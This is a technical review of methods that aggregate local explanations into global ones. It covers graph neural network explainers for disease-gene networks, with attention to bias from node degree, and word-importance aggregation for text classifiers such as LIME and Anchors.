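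### Are the differences larger than the noise?

Milchi's results do not show that any of the three methods has higher fidelity than the others. The mean's fidelity was only 0.006 higher than the shared mask's, and the methods explained different trained models. The methods rank in the same order by fidelity as by the accuracy of their models, so the models could account for the differences in fidelity.

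Milchi reports high variation between runs. In Janczak's similar experiment, fidelity had a standard deviation across ten trainings of 0.10 for the shared mask and 0.05 for separate masks. With that much variation, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.035, six times the gap that Milchi found. Detecting a true difference of 0.006 reliably would take roughly 3,000 runs of each method. Applying all three methods to each trained model and comparing the scores within models would take fewer runs.

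Janczak's averages don't consistently favour separate masks either. Separate masks scored 0.89 against 0.88 for the shared mask on GNN-SubNet's usual model, but 0.75 against 0.77 on a GCN and 0.83 against 0.90 on GraphSAGE.

The best evidence for separate masks comes from another test. In *Evaluating the explainability of graph neural networks for disease subnetwork detection*, Rajesh describes it as setting the unimportant genes to average values and checking whether the prediction stays the same. Milchi's text swaps the important and unimportant genes, but the pattern of scores fits Rajesh's definition better. When the test kept the top 30% of genes, the shared mask scored 0.736, the mean 0.815 and the median 0.808. The gap between the shared mask and the mean is about two standard errors by Janczak's figures for this kind of test, but it is the largest gap among several comparisons. When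 the test kept the top 50%, that gap shrank to 0.02 and the median scored below the shared mask.

The reported gene groups varied too. The GNN-SubNet paper published a top group of eight genes from one run: EGR2, HOXA2, HOXB2, HOXB13, MEIS1, MEIS2, TEAD1 and TEAD4. In Milchi's test, this group never came first in ten runs of GNN-SubNet, and came first once with the mean and once with the median. This difference is too small to favour the mean or the median over GNN-SubNet. If the group had a 10% chance of coming first in each run under every method, each method would still miss it in all ten runs about 35% of the time. But the test does show that GNN-SubNet does not reliably produce the published group on these data. Rajesh likewise found different groups every time the model was trained and explained.

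Milchi suggests fixing the random seed and then tuning it, but this would only select one of many possible answers. Reporting how often each group comes first would be more informative. The most common group in Milchi's runs had 38 proteins, and all three methods found it.

Better ways of combining masks can't compensate for a poor model. On breast cancer data, Pfeifer and colleagues report that GNN-SubNet's usual model had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Another type of GNN reached 0.90. Researchers would learn very little about breast cancer from explaining the first model, whether they used a mean, a median or a shared mask.

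### When graphs do not share their nodes

Averaging the values for MEIS1 makes sense because every patient's network contains that gene. Atoms in different molecules don't correspond in this way, so their scores can't be averaged node by node.

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) combines similar pieces of graphs instead of individual nodes. Its method, GLGExplainer, has four steps.

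1. Run an explainer on each graph, apply a cut-off and split the result into connected pieces.
2. Use a second GNN to convert each piece into ten numbers, so that pieces with similar roles get similar numbers.
3. Assign each piece to the nearest of several learned reference points. Each reference point represents a concept, such as a particular chemical group.
4. Train a small network to predict the original model's labels from the concepts in each graph, and convert what it learns into a logical formula.

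Unlike a ranking, the formula can express combinations. In one test, the researchers added three small patterns of nodes (houses, grids and wheels) to artificial graphs. A graph belonged to class 1 if it contained exactly two of the three. Counting shapes in the explanations for class 1 might rank all three highly, but the ranking would look much the same if any one shape were enough. GLGExplainer recovered the rule about pairs, and its predictions matched the model's on 96% of test graphs.

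It also exposed a mistake by the model. Graphs with all three shapes belonged to class 0, but the formula put them in class 1. This matched the model's behavior, since it had misclassified every such graph in the training data.

On a set of 4,337 molecules, GLGExplainer identified the nitro group, NO₂, as the sign that a molecule causes mutations. This matches known chemistry, but the test was not fully independent, because Azzolin and colleagues chose the explainer's cut-off by how well it recovered known patterns. The resulting formula used only two concepts, nitro groups and everything else, and matched the model's predictions on 81% of test molecules. Three or more fused carbon rings also tend to make a molecule mutagenic, but the formula has no separate concept for them.

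Concepts of this kind are less useful in large networks with detailed data at each node, where the same subgraph rarely occurs twice. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes groups of nodes with rules. The method compares nodes using the numbers that the GNN's final layers compute for them. For every training node, it lists the most similar nodes with the same predicted label, then counts how many lists each node appears in.

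This is also a frequency count, but it measures how typical a node is, not the effect of removing it. GnnXemplar adds one representative at a time, always choosing the one that covers the most nodes not yet covered, because taking the nodes with the highest counts could produce several near-duplicates. This greedy procedure guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage for the same number of representatives.

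A language model then writes a short program to separate the nodes that each representative covers from other nodes. It uses the program's errors to revise the rule, then translates the rule into ordinary language. In Cora, for instance, the rule for neural network papers combines words such as "backpropagation" with the presence of other neural network papers within two steps. A node ranking might list influential papers but would not give these conditions.

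Across eight graphs, GnnXemplar's rules matched the model's labels for 78% to 93% of test nodes. GLGExplainer, which Armgaan and colleagues had to adapt from labelling whole graphs to labelling nodes, produced no formula on three of these graphs and ran out of memory on three others. On the remaining two, it matched the model only 22% and 30% of the time.

The rules can also reveal what a model has wrongly learned. In a network of users of a question-answering website, inactive users connect mainly to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule linked inactive users to other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues examined the model's predictions and found that it had labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too.

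Matching the labels still doesn't prove that a rule describes the model's calculation. GnnXemplar gives the language model a summary of the labels that the GNN predicts for neighbouring nodes, but the GNN never receives those labels as input. A rule based on them may match the GNN's prediction without identifying the words or links that produced it.

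## Breast cancer: how a gene's number of connections affects its score

Arike's removal test did not settle whether a frequency count adds any information beyond a node's degree. A useful baseline is the influence a node would have if only the network's structure mattered. A node's score is evidence about what the model has learned only to the extent that it differs from this baseline.

### What the network alone predicts

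In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) measure the influence of node y on node x by how much a small change in y's data would change x's final numbers. They consider a GCN in which every node averages its own numbers with those of its neighbours. They prove that, with k layers, y's expected share of the total influence on x equals the probability that a k-step random walk from x ends at y. At each step, the walk is as likely to stay where it is as to move to any one of the neighbours.

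The proof splits y's influence on x into paths through the network. At each node on a path, averaging divides the signal by the node's degree plus one, which matches the probability of that step in the random walk. The model also multiplies the signal by learned weights and blocks it wherever a node's internal value would be negative. Xu and colleagues assume that every path is equally likely to get through, so these factors cancel when influence is expressed as shares. Real models only approximate this, but heat maps of influence in trained GCNs looked much like the random-walk probabilities.

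The sum of y's shares over every x is the total influence y would have from structure alone. For example, in a one-layer model, a hub with four leaves (nodes with no other links) averages five nodes, itself and the leaves, so each supplies 1/5 of the hub's result. Each leaf averages two nodes, itself and the hub, so each supplies 1/2 of the leaf's result.

- Hub: 1/5 + 4 × 1/2 = 2.2
- Each leaf: 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.7

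The hub therefore has about three times the influence of a leaf before any training. If we leave out each node's influence on its own prediction, as Arike's measure does, the totals are 2.0 for the hub and 0.2 for a leaf.

A second layer changes the totals to 1.84 and 0.79. After many steps, the starting point no longer matters. According to *Identifying vital nodes through augmented random walks on higher-order networks* (2023), the probability of being at a node then equals its degree divided by twice the number of edges. Here the walk can also stay where it is, which adds one to each node's degree, and the totals settle at about 1.92 and 0.77.

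A gene's score also depends on its neighbours' degrees. In the one-layer model, a gene with four neighbours that each have 99 links scores 1/5 + 4/100 = 0.24, less than a leaf scores.

The baseline also depends on how the model combines messages. With the multipliers of a standard GCN, the hub scores about 1.5 and each leaf about 0.8. *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) proves that influence in an untrained GCN of this kind grows with the square root of degree, if each node's neighbours are close to a random sample. Its plots for Cora and three other graphs also show influence rising with degree.

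Some models add up messages without dividing them. If all paths count equally, a node's score in a one-layer model of this kind is its degree plus one, which is 5 for the hub and 2 for a leaf. With two layers, the hub scores 13, while the gene with four highly connected neighbours scores 405 because every path through those neighbours counts in full. The same gene can therefore rank near the bottom in one baseline and near the top in another.

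A hub's high score can be correct even when its baseline is also high. The averaging model uses the hub's data in all five predictions, so an explainer that ranks the hub first is faithful. Hubs may also matter in biology. *A comparative study of cancer proteins in the human protein-protein interaction network* found that 342 cancer proteins had an average of 25.4 interactions, compared with 8.3 for control proteins.

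Research attention may account for part of that gap, as Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro (2015) caution in *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements*. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.57 between a protein's degree and how often researchers had tested it for partners. When they simulated a cell in which no proteins interact, realistic testing frequencies and a small rate of false positives were enough to produce a network with hubs.

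Gersting, Cramer and colleagues (2026), in *Peroxisomal interactome mapping enables network-based modelling of function and disease*, compared the number of links that disease proteins and other proteins have in two networks. In the first, compiled from databases, disease proteins averaged 29.7 links and other proteins 12.8. The second covered 173 proteins associated with peroxisomes, small compartments in the cell, and most of its links came from a systematic screen of protein pairs. Its averages were 8.9 and 7.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the second network is small and specialised, this result doesn't rule out a real difference elsewhere.

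### Four explainers on graphs with known answers

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) compared Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer with two other explainers, saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Saliency is the size of the gradient at the actual input. LRP works backwards from the model's output, dividing the score at each layer among the numbers that contributed to it.

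The first experiment used artificial graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, with one number at each node and a known rule for the label. The label depended on a single node, a hub and its neighbours, a connected group of five nodes (a "pathway"), or a chain of five nodes with increasing weights (a "cascade"). A GNN was trained for each type of rule, and its predictions on 20 test graphs were explained. The table shows the share of the total absolute score that went to the nodes that determined the label. The last column shows what that share would be if all nodes had equal scores.

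| Signal | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Hub and neighbours | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 | Depends on the hub's degree |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP clearly did best on this measure. On pathways and cascades, saliency and GNNExplainer were only slightly better than equal scores.

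The order of the methods changes if we count how often each ranks the correct node first. When a single node determined the label, saliency ranked it first in every graph, GNNExplainer in 90%, and Integrated Gradients and LRP in 70%. Counting how often a node ranks first would therefore favour saliency, while summing scores would favour Integrated Gradients or LRP.

Higgins and colleagues also report how often the top five nodes included at least one correct node. The figures are between 0.9 and 1 throughout, but this test is very easy for pathways and cascades, because five nodes picked at random from twelve would include at least one of the five correct ones 97% of the time.

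The hub test put the signal in the hub and its neighbours, so an explainer that always ranked well-connected nodes highly would also have done well. Putting the signal in poorly connected nodes, with an irrelevant hub elsewhere in the graph, would show whether the explainer detects the signal or just ranks nodes by their number of connections.

### A score of zero for the hub

On real data, Higgins and colleagues trained a three-layer GNN to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue. They used gene activity from 1,222 samples, 1,109 of them from tumours, and a protein network with 100,000 edges from the STRING database. The model adds up messages from each gene's neighbours, then averages over all genes to make one prediction per sample. Its balanced accuracy on validation data was 89.7%.

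They averaged each gene's absolute score over the samples and grouped genes by their distance from four well-known cancer genes. These are the averages for Integrated Gradients.

| Cancer gene | The gene itself | 1 step away | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| BRCA1 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 |
| ESR1 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.017 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
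| MYC | 0 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |

Higgins and colleagues call this an "eye-of-the-storm" pattern. Ranking genes by their own scores, or by how often each passed a cut-off, would put all four cancer genes at the bottom and their neighbours much higher. Of the 50 highest-scoring genes, 24 were in MYC's immediate neighbourhood, compared with about five expected by chance.

Higgins and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that biological signal is often spread across neighbourhoods. But a score of exactly zero is suspicious, because even an unimportant gene would normally get a small positive average. LRP and GNNExplainer also scored BRCA1 at exactly zero, whereas saliency scored ESR1 at 0.040 and TP53 at 0.035.

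Missing data would explain this. If the model received zeros instead of these genes' activity values, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give them zero attribution. LRP would too, because it also multiplies by the input, and a GNNExplainer mask has no effect on a value that is already zero. Only saliency would still measure how sensitive the model is to each gene. Checking the input values for the four genes would show whether their data is missing.

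If TP53's inputs were zero, the scores correctly show that the model didn't use TP53's own activity. Removing TP53 could still change the output considerably, because the node also passes messages between its neighbours. Attributions for a node's own data don't measure this effect.

The peak around each hub also comes from relatively few genes. The average Integrated Gradients score was 4 to 11 times as high inside the four neighbourhoods as outside, but a random gene from inside outscored a random gene from outside only 26% to 29% of the time. So most neighbours must have had low scores, while a few had very high ones.

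The pattern may not be specific to cancer genes. Genes next to any hub have many paths to the rest of the network, which could raise their scores in a model that adds up messages. The same plot for hubs with no known link to cancer would show whether the pattern is unusual.

### Does combining explainers reduce the dependence on degree?

To find genes at the centre of such a pattern, Higgins and colleagues gave each gene a hub score based on its surroundings:

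hub score = (mean score 1 step away + mean score 2 steps away) / (2 × mean score 3 or more steps away).

A consensus method combines several explainers. It converts each explainer's scores to percentiles, takes a weighted average, and computes the hub score from the result. The first version weighted Integrated Gradients and saliency at 1 each and LRP at 0.5. A tuned version dropped LRP and weighted Integrated Gradients at 0.69 and saliency at 0.31.

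They then compared hub scores with degree using rank correlation and R². Rank correlation compares how the two measures order the genes. R² is the share of the variation in hub scores that a straight-line fit to the logarithm of degree explains.

| Hub score from | Rank correlation with degree | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.196 |
| Consensus, untuned | 0.69 | 0.023 |
| Consensus, tuned | 0.79 | 0.023 |

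Higgins and colleagues conclude from the lower R² that the consensus greatly reduces the bias towards well-connected genes. But a ranking uses only the order of the scores, while R² also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose 100 genes have evenly spaced log-degrees. The 99 least connected have hub scores of 1 to 99, in order of degree, and the best connected has a score of 100,000. The hub score ranks the genes exactly as degree does, so the rank correlation is 1, but R² is only 0.03 because a straight line can't fit the one score of 100,000.

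The real consensus scores have similar extremes. TP53, in fifth place, has an untuned score of 983, while BRCA1, at rank 149, has 28. We therefore can't infer much about the ranking from the low R². By rank correlation, the untuned consensus depends on degree almost as much as Integrated Gradients does, and the tuned version depends on it more. For the same reason, R² values near zero for saliency and LRP don't show that their rankings are independent of degree.

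The formula may contribute to the extreme scores. An average of percentiles can't exceed the maximum percentile, so a hub can score 983 only if the distant genes average about a thousandth of that maximum or less. A gene with thousands of neighbours has relatively few genes three or more steps away, so its score can depend heavily on that small group.

### The four cancer genes after correction

Higgins and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of degree. They fitted a straight line that predicts the hub score from log-degree, subtracted the prediction from each gene's score, and ranked the genes again. The table shows ranks among about 11,000 genes before and after this correction.

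| Hub score from | TP53 | BRCA1 | ESR1 | MYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 79 → 194 | 900 → 2,037 | 20 → 27 | 27 → 51 |
| Consensus, untuned | 5 → 5 | 149 → 296 | 70 → 75 | 151 → 869 |
| Consensus, tuned | 5 → 5 | 72 → 76 | 70 → 70 | 54 → 58 |
| GNNExplainer | 8,611 → 1,865 | 8,948 → 3,252 | 6,714 → 2,210 | 7,718 → 1,732 |

GNNExplainer's ranks improved because its hub scores tended to fall as degree rose. The tuned consensus hardly changed, which Higgins and colleagues take as evidence that it captures more than degree. However, the correction is too small to test this for the top genes. If the logarithm is natural, the fitted line predicts a tuned score of about 25 for a gene with TP53's 2,055 neighbours. Subtracting 25 from TP53's score of 1,071 leaves 1,046, so its rank was unlikely to change. Fitting the line to ranks instead of raw scores would give a more meaningful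 correction.

The scores reflect something besides degree, though it is unclear what. Integrated Gradients ranks ESR1 above TP53 both before and after the correction, even though ESR1 has fewer than half as many neighbours.

The high ranks that the tuned consensus gives these four genes are also weak evidence that it would find other cancer genes. Higgins and colleagues chose its weights with a grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best one. They don't say how they judged which was best or mention setting any genes aside for testing, and they illustrate the improvement with the same four genes. If they chose the weights to rank these genes highly, the high ranks show only that the search worked.

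The four genes influenced even the untuned consensus, since the pattern around them inspired the hub score and the explainers' performance on them guided the initial weights. It still ranked only two of the four higher than Integrated Gradients did. TP53 rose from 79th to 5th and BRCA1 from 900th to 149th, but ESR1 fell from 20th to 70th and MYC from 27th to 151st. A fairer test would fix the weights and then rank other established breast cancer genes, such as PIK3CA and GATA3.

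The top 100 genes from Integrated Gradients included many for protein production, among them 19 of the 86 genes in one such pathway. The top 100 genes in the consensus lists included more for immune and growth signalling, including some in the ERBB2 pathway, which has a known role in breast cancer. This looks like an improvement, but there is no control list of equally well-connected genes, as was also the case for XGDAG's enrichment results.

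### Comparing genes with equally connected ones

A degree-matched control addresses this problem by comparing a gene only with genes that have a similar number of links. *Network enrichment analysis* explains that a random list is not enough because most genes in a biological network have few links. A random list will therefore contain far fewer hubs than the list being tested.

For a single gene with score s, the procedure has three steps.

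1. Find a group of control genes with similar degrees and no known link to the disease.
2. Compute their scores in exactly the same way.
3. Calculate P = (1 + the number of controls that score at least s) / (1 + the number of controls).

Suppose ESR1 has 200 controls. If nine of them score at least as high, P is 10/201, or about 0.05, and ESR1 stands out even among equally connected genes. If 80 do, P is about 0.40, and its high overall rank is probably due largely to its degree. Researchers often report a z-score instead, which is s minus the controls' average, divided by their standard deviation. That works poorly for the consensus scores, because a single control with a score near 1,000 would greatly inflate the standard deviation.

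The same idea works for groups of genes. Gersting and colleagues ranked 2,186 drugs by how close their target proteins were to a group of disease proteins. For each drug, they compared this distance with the distances from 1,000 random draws that preserved degree. Higgins and colleagues, who call for degree-matched controls in their conclusion, could similarly compare the average rank of their four genes with that of 1,000 matched sets of four.

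Good matches are hardest to find for the largest hubs, because few genes have close to 2,000 neighbours. Matching on degree also ignores the neighbours' own degrees, which accounted for the difference between 2.2 and 0.24 in the averaging model.

Another approach scrambles the network while keeping every gene's degree. In *Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow*, Kersting, Bucheron and colleagues (2026) repeatedly picked two edges, A–B and C–D, and replaced them with A–D and B–C. They tested six methods that expand a set of known disease genes into a larger group. Groups from the scrambled and original networks typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3, so the methods didn't rely on degree alone. But for three of the six, reliance on degree grew significantly with the size of the network. The equivalent test for the breast cancer model would be to retrain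 it on scrambled networks and check whether TP53 still came fifth.

Researchers can also keep the network and scramble the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, did this for P-NET, a neural network that predicts from genetic data whether a patient's prostate cancer has spread. Its internal connections follow known links between genes and pathways. In one control, they made every input a perfect predictor, so only the network's structure could make some nodes more important than others. In another, they shuffled the labels so there was nothing real to learn. In both cases, some nodes had consistently high importance across about 50 retrained models.

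P-NET already adjusts importance for degree, but this did not remove the effect of structure. The adjusted scores still correlated strongly with broader measures of a node's position, such as how many other nodes can send information to it.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny then subtracted each node's importance under shuffled labels from its importance under the real ones. TP53's corrected score was negative, which suggests that its position in the network accounted for its high original score. The androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, kept a clearly positive score. They also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. Correlations between the importance scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the subtraction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. The corrected scores are more specific to each cancer, but they could miss genes that matter in all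 four.

Failing to correct for degree can make new disease genes harder to find. *DADA* reports that standard random-walk methods ranked highly connected disease genes very well but did poorly on those with fewer than six known links, which are often the least studied.

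## Text classifiers: correcting for how often a word occurs

Common words in text, like hubs in networks, have more chances to appear in explanations. Suppose a spam filter labels 1,000 short messages. "The" occurs in 900 of them, and the explainer wrongly selects it in 5% of those, or 45 messages. "Prize" occurs in only 40, and the explainer rightly selects it in 90% of those, or 36 messages. The frequency count ranks "the" first, while the selection rate ranks "prize" first, at 0.90 against 0.05.

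### LIME's global score

LIME explains a prediction by deleting random words from a document, running the classifier on the altered copies, and fitting a linear model to the results. The linear model uses a limited number of words, and each word's weight is its attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, also define a global score for each word j,

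I(j) = √( Σ |W(i, j)| ),

where W(i, j) is the word's weight in the explanation of document i, and the sum covers all documents. If every weight is 0 or 1, the sum is the frequency count. The square root doesn't change the order of the words, so "the" would still beat "prize".

Ribeiro and colleagues designed the score to choose a few documents for a person to inspect. Their procedure, submodular pick, repeatedly adds the document that most raises the total score of the words in the chosen explanations, counting each word once. Suppose the explanations of four messages are {free, prize}, {free, prize}, {free} and {claim}, with all weights equal to 1. "Free" scores √3, "prize" √2 and "claim" 1. Once the first message is chosen, the second and third would add nothing, so the procedure picks the fourth, even though "claim" has the lowest score. Counting each word once also limits the harm from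 common words, because "the" adds nothing after a chosen explanation contains it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure with two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). It relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and happened to mark posts about atheism. People saw explanations of a few posts and judged which classifier would generalise better. They were right more often when submodular pick had chosen the posts than when the posts were chosen at random. This result supports using submodular pick to choose documents, but the experiment didn't test how well the score ranks words.

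### Averaging and homogeneity

That test came from van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. They object that LIME's score assumes more common words have larger effects, and propose two alternatives.

Average importance divides the sum of a word's absolute weights by the number of explanations in which its weight isn't zero. This corrects for occurrence only if LIME gives a weight to every word in the document. If LIME keeps only ten words per document, the average ignores every document that contains the word but where it wasn't among the ten. If a word occurs in 100 documents and LIME keeps it in only one, with a weight of 0.8, its average is 0.8 instead of 0.008. *NormLime* (2019) also averages only over the explanations that use a feature.

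Homogeneity-weighted importance lowers the score of words that matter to many classes. It first computes the word's share for each class c,

p(c) = √S(c) / Σ √S(c′),

where S(c) is the sum of the word's absolute weights in documents that the model assigned to class c, and the lower sum covers all classes. The entropy H of these shares is 0 if the word matters to only one class and highest if it matters equally to all. The final score is

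I(j) × (1 − (H − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)),

where Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. If the explainer names "the" equally often in spam and in ordinary mail, its score falls to zero. "Prize" keeps its full score of √36 = 6 if the explainer names it only in spam.

The penalty can be harsh. With two classes and entropies that span the full range, a word with 90% of its weight in one class loses 81% of its score, partly because the square roots turn a 9:1 split into 3:1. Without them in the shares, the loss would be 47%.

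To compare the rankings, van der Linden and colleagues removed words from each document in order of global rank and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They then averaged these drops over 0 to K removals. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6 after one removal and to 0.5 after two, the result for K = 2 is (0 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3, or 0.23.

Van der Linden and colleagues used 3,000 review sentences labeled positive or negative, and about 20,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics. On both, removing words by LIME's global score did only slightly better than removing them at random, and the first words removed had no more effect than random ones. Average importance did best on the reviews and homogeneity weighting on the newsgroups. The researchers suggest that the number of classes explains this difference. Evidence against one of two classes is evidence for the other, but when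 there are 20, a word that is decisive for hockey may get low weights in posts about other topics, which pull down its average.

However, the test favours averaging, because the explanations and the test cases came from the same documents. If a word occurs in only one document, its global average equals its local score there. In a document full of rare words, the global ranking is therefore close to the local one, and a good result may show only that LIME's local explanations work.

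### Counting anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced an explainer that returns a rule instead of weights. The rule is a set of words called an anchor. If those words stay and similar words randomly replace the others, the model gives the same label at least 95% of the time. For "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" anchor a positive label. An anchor resembles an abductive explanation, but it makes the prediction highly likely rather than certain.

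Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, counted single-word anchors. Irrelevant words can easily qualify as anchors. If a prediction survives 96% of random changes regardless of which word is kept, keeping "the" will pass a 95% threshold. They warn that adding up noisy scores favours common words, and that dividing by the number of occurrences favours words that occur once.

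For documents assigned to one class, let A⁺ be the number of times a word occurs as an anchor and A⁻ the number of times it occurs otherwise. LIME's score becomes √A⁺, and average importance becomes A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻), which is the selection rate. Mor and colleagues add a score based on a model in which each anchor is genuine with probability α:

q = (1/α) × A⁺/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻/ΣA⁻,

where the sums cover all words. With α = 1, the second term vanishes and the score ranks words by count. Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5.

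Suppose all 1,000 messages belong to one class and contain 1,000 anchors and 19,000 other words. Up to scaling, the formula then subtracts one anchor for every 38 other occurrences. "The" scores 45 − 855/38 = 22.5, "prize" scores 35.9, and a word that occurs once, as an anchor, scores 1. The formula fixes both faults here, but the scores depend on the totals. If the messages were longer and contained 100,000 other words, "the" would lose only 4.3 and rank first again.

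Mor and colleagues tested the scores on two sets of tweets and two sets of Amazon reviews, using texts of at most 200 characters. They explained DeBERTa, a language model trained here as a classifier. These are some of the top words for toy reviews that it labelled as genuine.

| Ranking | Top words |
|---|---|
| Frequency count | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke |
| Selection rate | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone |
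| Mor and colleagues' score | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste |

Deleting function words such as "the" and "it" from the list, a common shortcut, would also delete "not" and "but", which top both the first and the last ranking.

Mor and colleagues ran a removal test in which they deleted the same top 20 words from every document and left documents without those words unchanged. The selection rate did worst, although average importance had done best on the two-class task in the earlier test. The different explainers may have contributed, but the new test also favours common words, because deleting a word that occurs in only one of 10,000 documents can change only one prediction. The new score had the steepest initial effect, but the plain count and homogeneity weighting did about as well overall. An irrelevant word like "the" does little harm to the plain count's result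 in this test, since it takes up only one of the 20 places.

Mor and colleagues also wrote eight sentences, each containing a top-ranked word, and added each sentence to every document with the opposite label. This lowered accuracy by 32% to 62%. When they replaced the top-ranked word with a similar one, or left it out, accuracy fell by only 0% to 8%. Adding "It is just a small item" lowered accuracy by 60%, but by only 8% when "usual" replaced "small". This is good evidence that the words influence the model. It doesn't show that the new score finds better words than the count, because they didn't try words that only the count ranked highly.

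Aggregation can also make explanations that take less computing time good enough. The original Anchors software took almost two days on 10,000 documents. Better code cut this to just over an hour, and further shortcuts made the calculation up to 30 times faster. One shortcut, accepting less statistical certainty about each anchor, usually improved the top 20 as well. Random errors tend to cancel over many documents, but a systematic tendency to name "the" does not. The errors may be larger in long texts, since *A Sea of Words* (2022) reports that Anchors was less stable on reviews averaging 133 words than on those averaging 11.

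### Smoothing the selection rate

A word that occurs once and appears in that document's explanation has a selection rate of 100%. Mor and colleagues tried excluding words with fewer than five occurrences, but a word named five times out of five would still outrank "prize". Smoothing makes the correction gradual:

smoothed rate = (c + s × r) / (n + s),

where c is the word's count, n is its number of opportunities and r is the average rate for all words. The formula acts as if every word had s extra opportunities at the average rate. The table uses r = 0.05 and s = 10, and adds the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, which also penalises small samples.

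| Word | Count | Opportunities | Selection rate | Smoothed rate | Lower end of Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 45 | 900 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| prize | 36 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| voucher | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| zebra | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Both corrections put "prize" first, but neither measures how many predictions a word affects. If "free" occurs in 400 messages and appears in the explanations for half of them, its rate is lower than that of "prize", yet deleting it might change far more outputs. Subtracting the expected number of errors from the number of explanations that include a word takes this into account. With an error rate of 5%, "free" scores 200 − 20 = 180, "prize" 36 − 2 = 34, and "the" 45 − 45 = 0. However, the error rate is difficult to estimate and may differ between words.

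*LECTOR* (2025), which describes a system for summarising what students read in e-books, instead multiplies each score by k/(k + f), where f is the word's frequency. With k = 0.001, a word that makes up 4.5% of the text keeps about 2% of its score, and one that makes up 0.2% keeps a third. This penalises "not" as heavily as an equally common irrelevant word.

### Opportunities in a graph

The same smoothing formula applies to a GNN, where a node's opportunities are the receptive fields or graphs that contain it. In the row of five papers, the average selection rate is 13/19. Smoothing towards this average with s = 10 reduces T's lead over R from 0.20 to 0.03.

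If explanations have a fixed size, the size of each receptive field matters too. An explainer that picked ten nodes at random would select each node 83% of the time in a field of 12 nodes, but only 2% of the time in a field of 500. A node's expected count under random selection is the sum of k/n(i) over the fields that contain it, where k is the number of nodes kept and n(i) is the size of field i.

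Suppose a node at the edge of the network is in two fields of 12 nodes each and appears in both explanations. Its selection rate is 1, but its count is only 1.2 times the expected 1.7. Another node is in 40 fields of 500 nodes each and appears in 12 explanations. Its selection rate is 0.3, but its count is 15 times the expected 0.8. Short and long documents create the same problem for words.

### Keeping a few local models

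Even a well-corrected ranking gives each word only one position. "Not" supports a positive label in "not bad" and a negative one in "not good", but a ranking by absolute weight hides the difference. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects chatbots posing as customers. The system keeps some of the context by ranking words separately for each type of statement, such as stating a preferred hotel area.

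A small set of explanations can cover many cases. In a simulation with data on released prisoners, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a random anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about half.

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) chooses among local models that can also make predictions for other inputs. It runs every local model on every data point, records how far each prediction is from the original model's, and then selects local models one at a time. The balanced version gives equal weight to reducing the average error and to increasing coverage, the share of points for which at least one chosen model is accurate enough. Submodular pick instead measures coverage by important words.

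Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on twelve datasets, usually starting with 500 local explanations. About five local models were often enough to match the full set on new data. On a dataset about people's incomes, ExplainReduce matched or beat both submodular pick and the method that Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) proposed in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*. Their method maximises coverage while requiring a minimum accuracy from every chosen model. It took hundreds or thousands of seconds, while ExplainReduce took seconds.

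On the same data, however, a single linear model had a lower average error on new cases than even the full set of local models, although it was accurate enough for only about 60% of points. The local models may have done worse partly because Seppäläinen and colleagues had to match each new case to a local model through its nearest neighbour in the training data.

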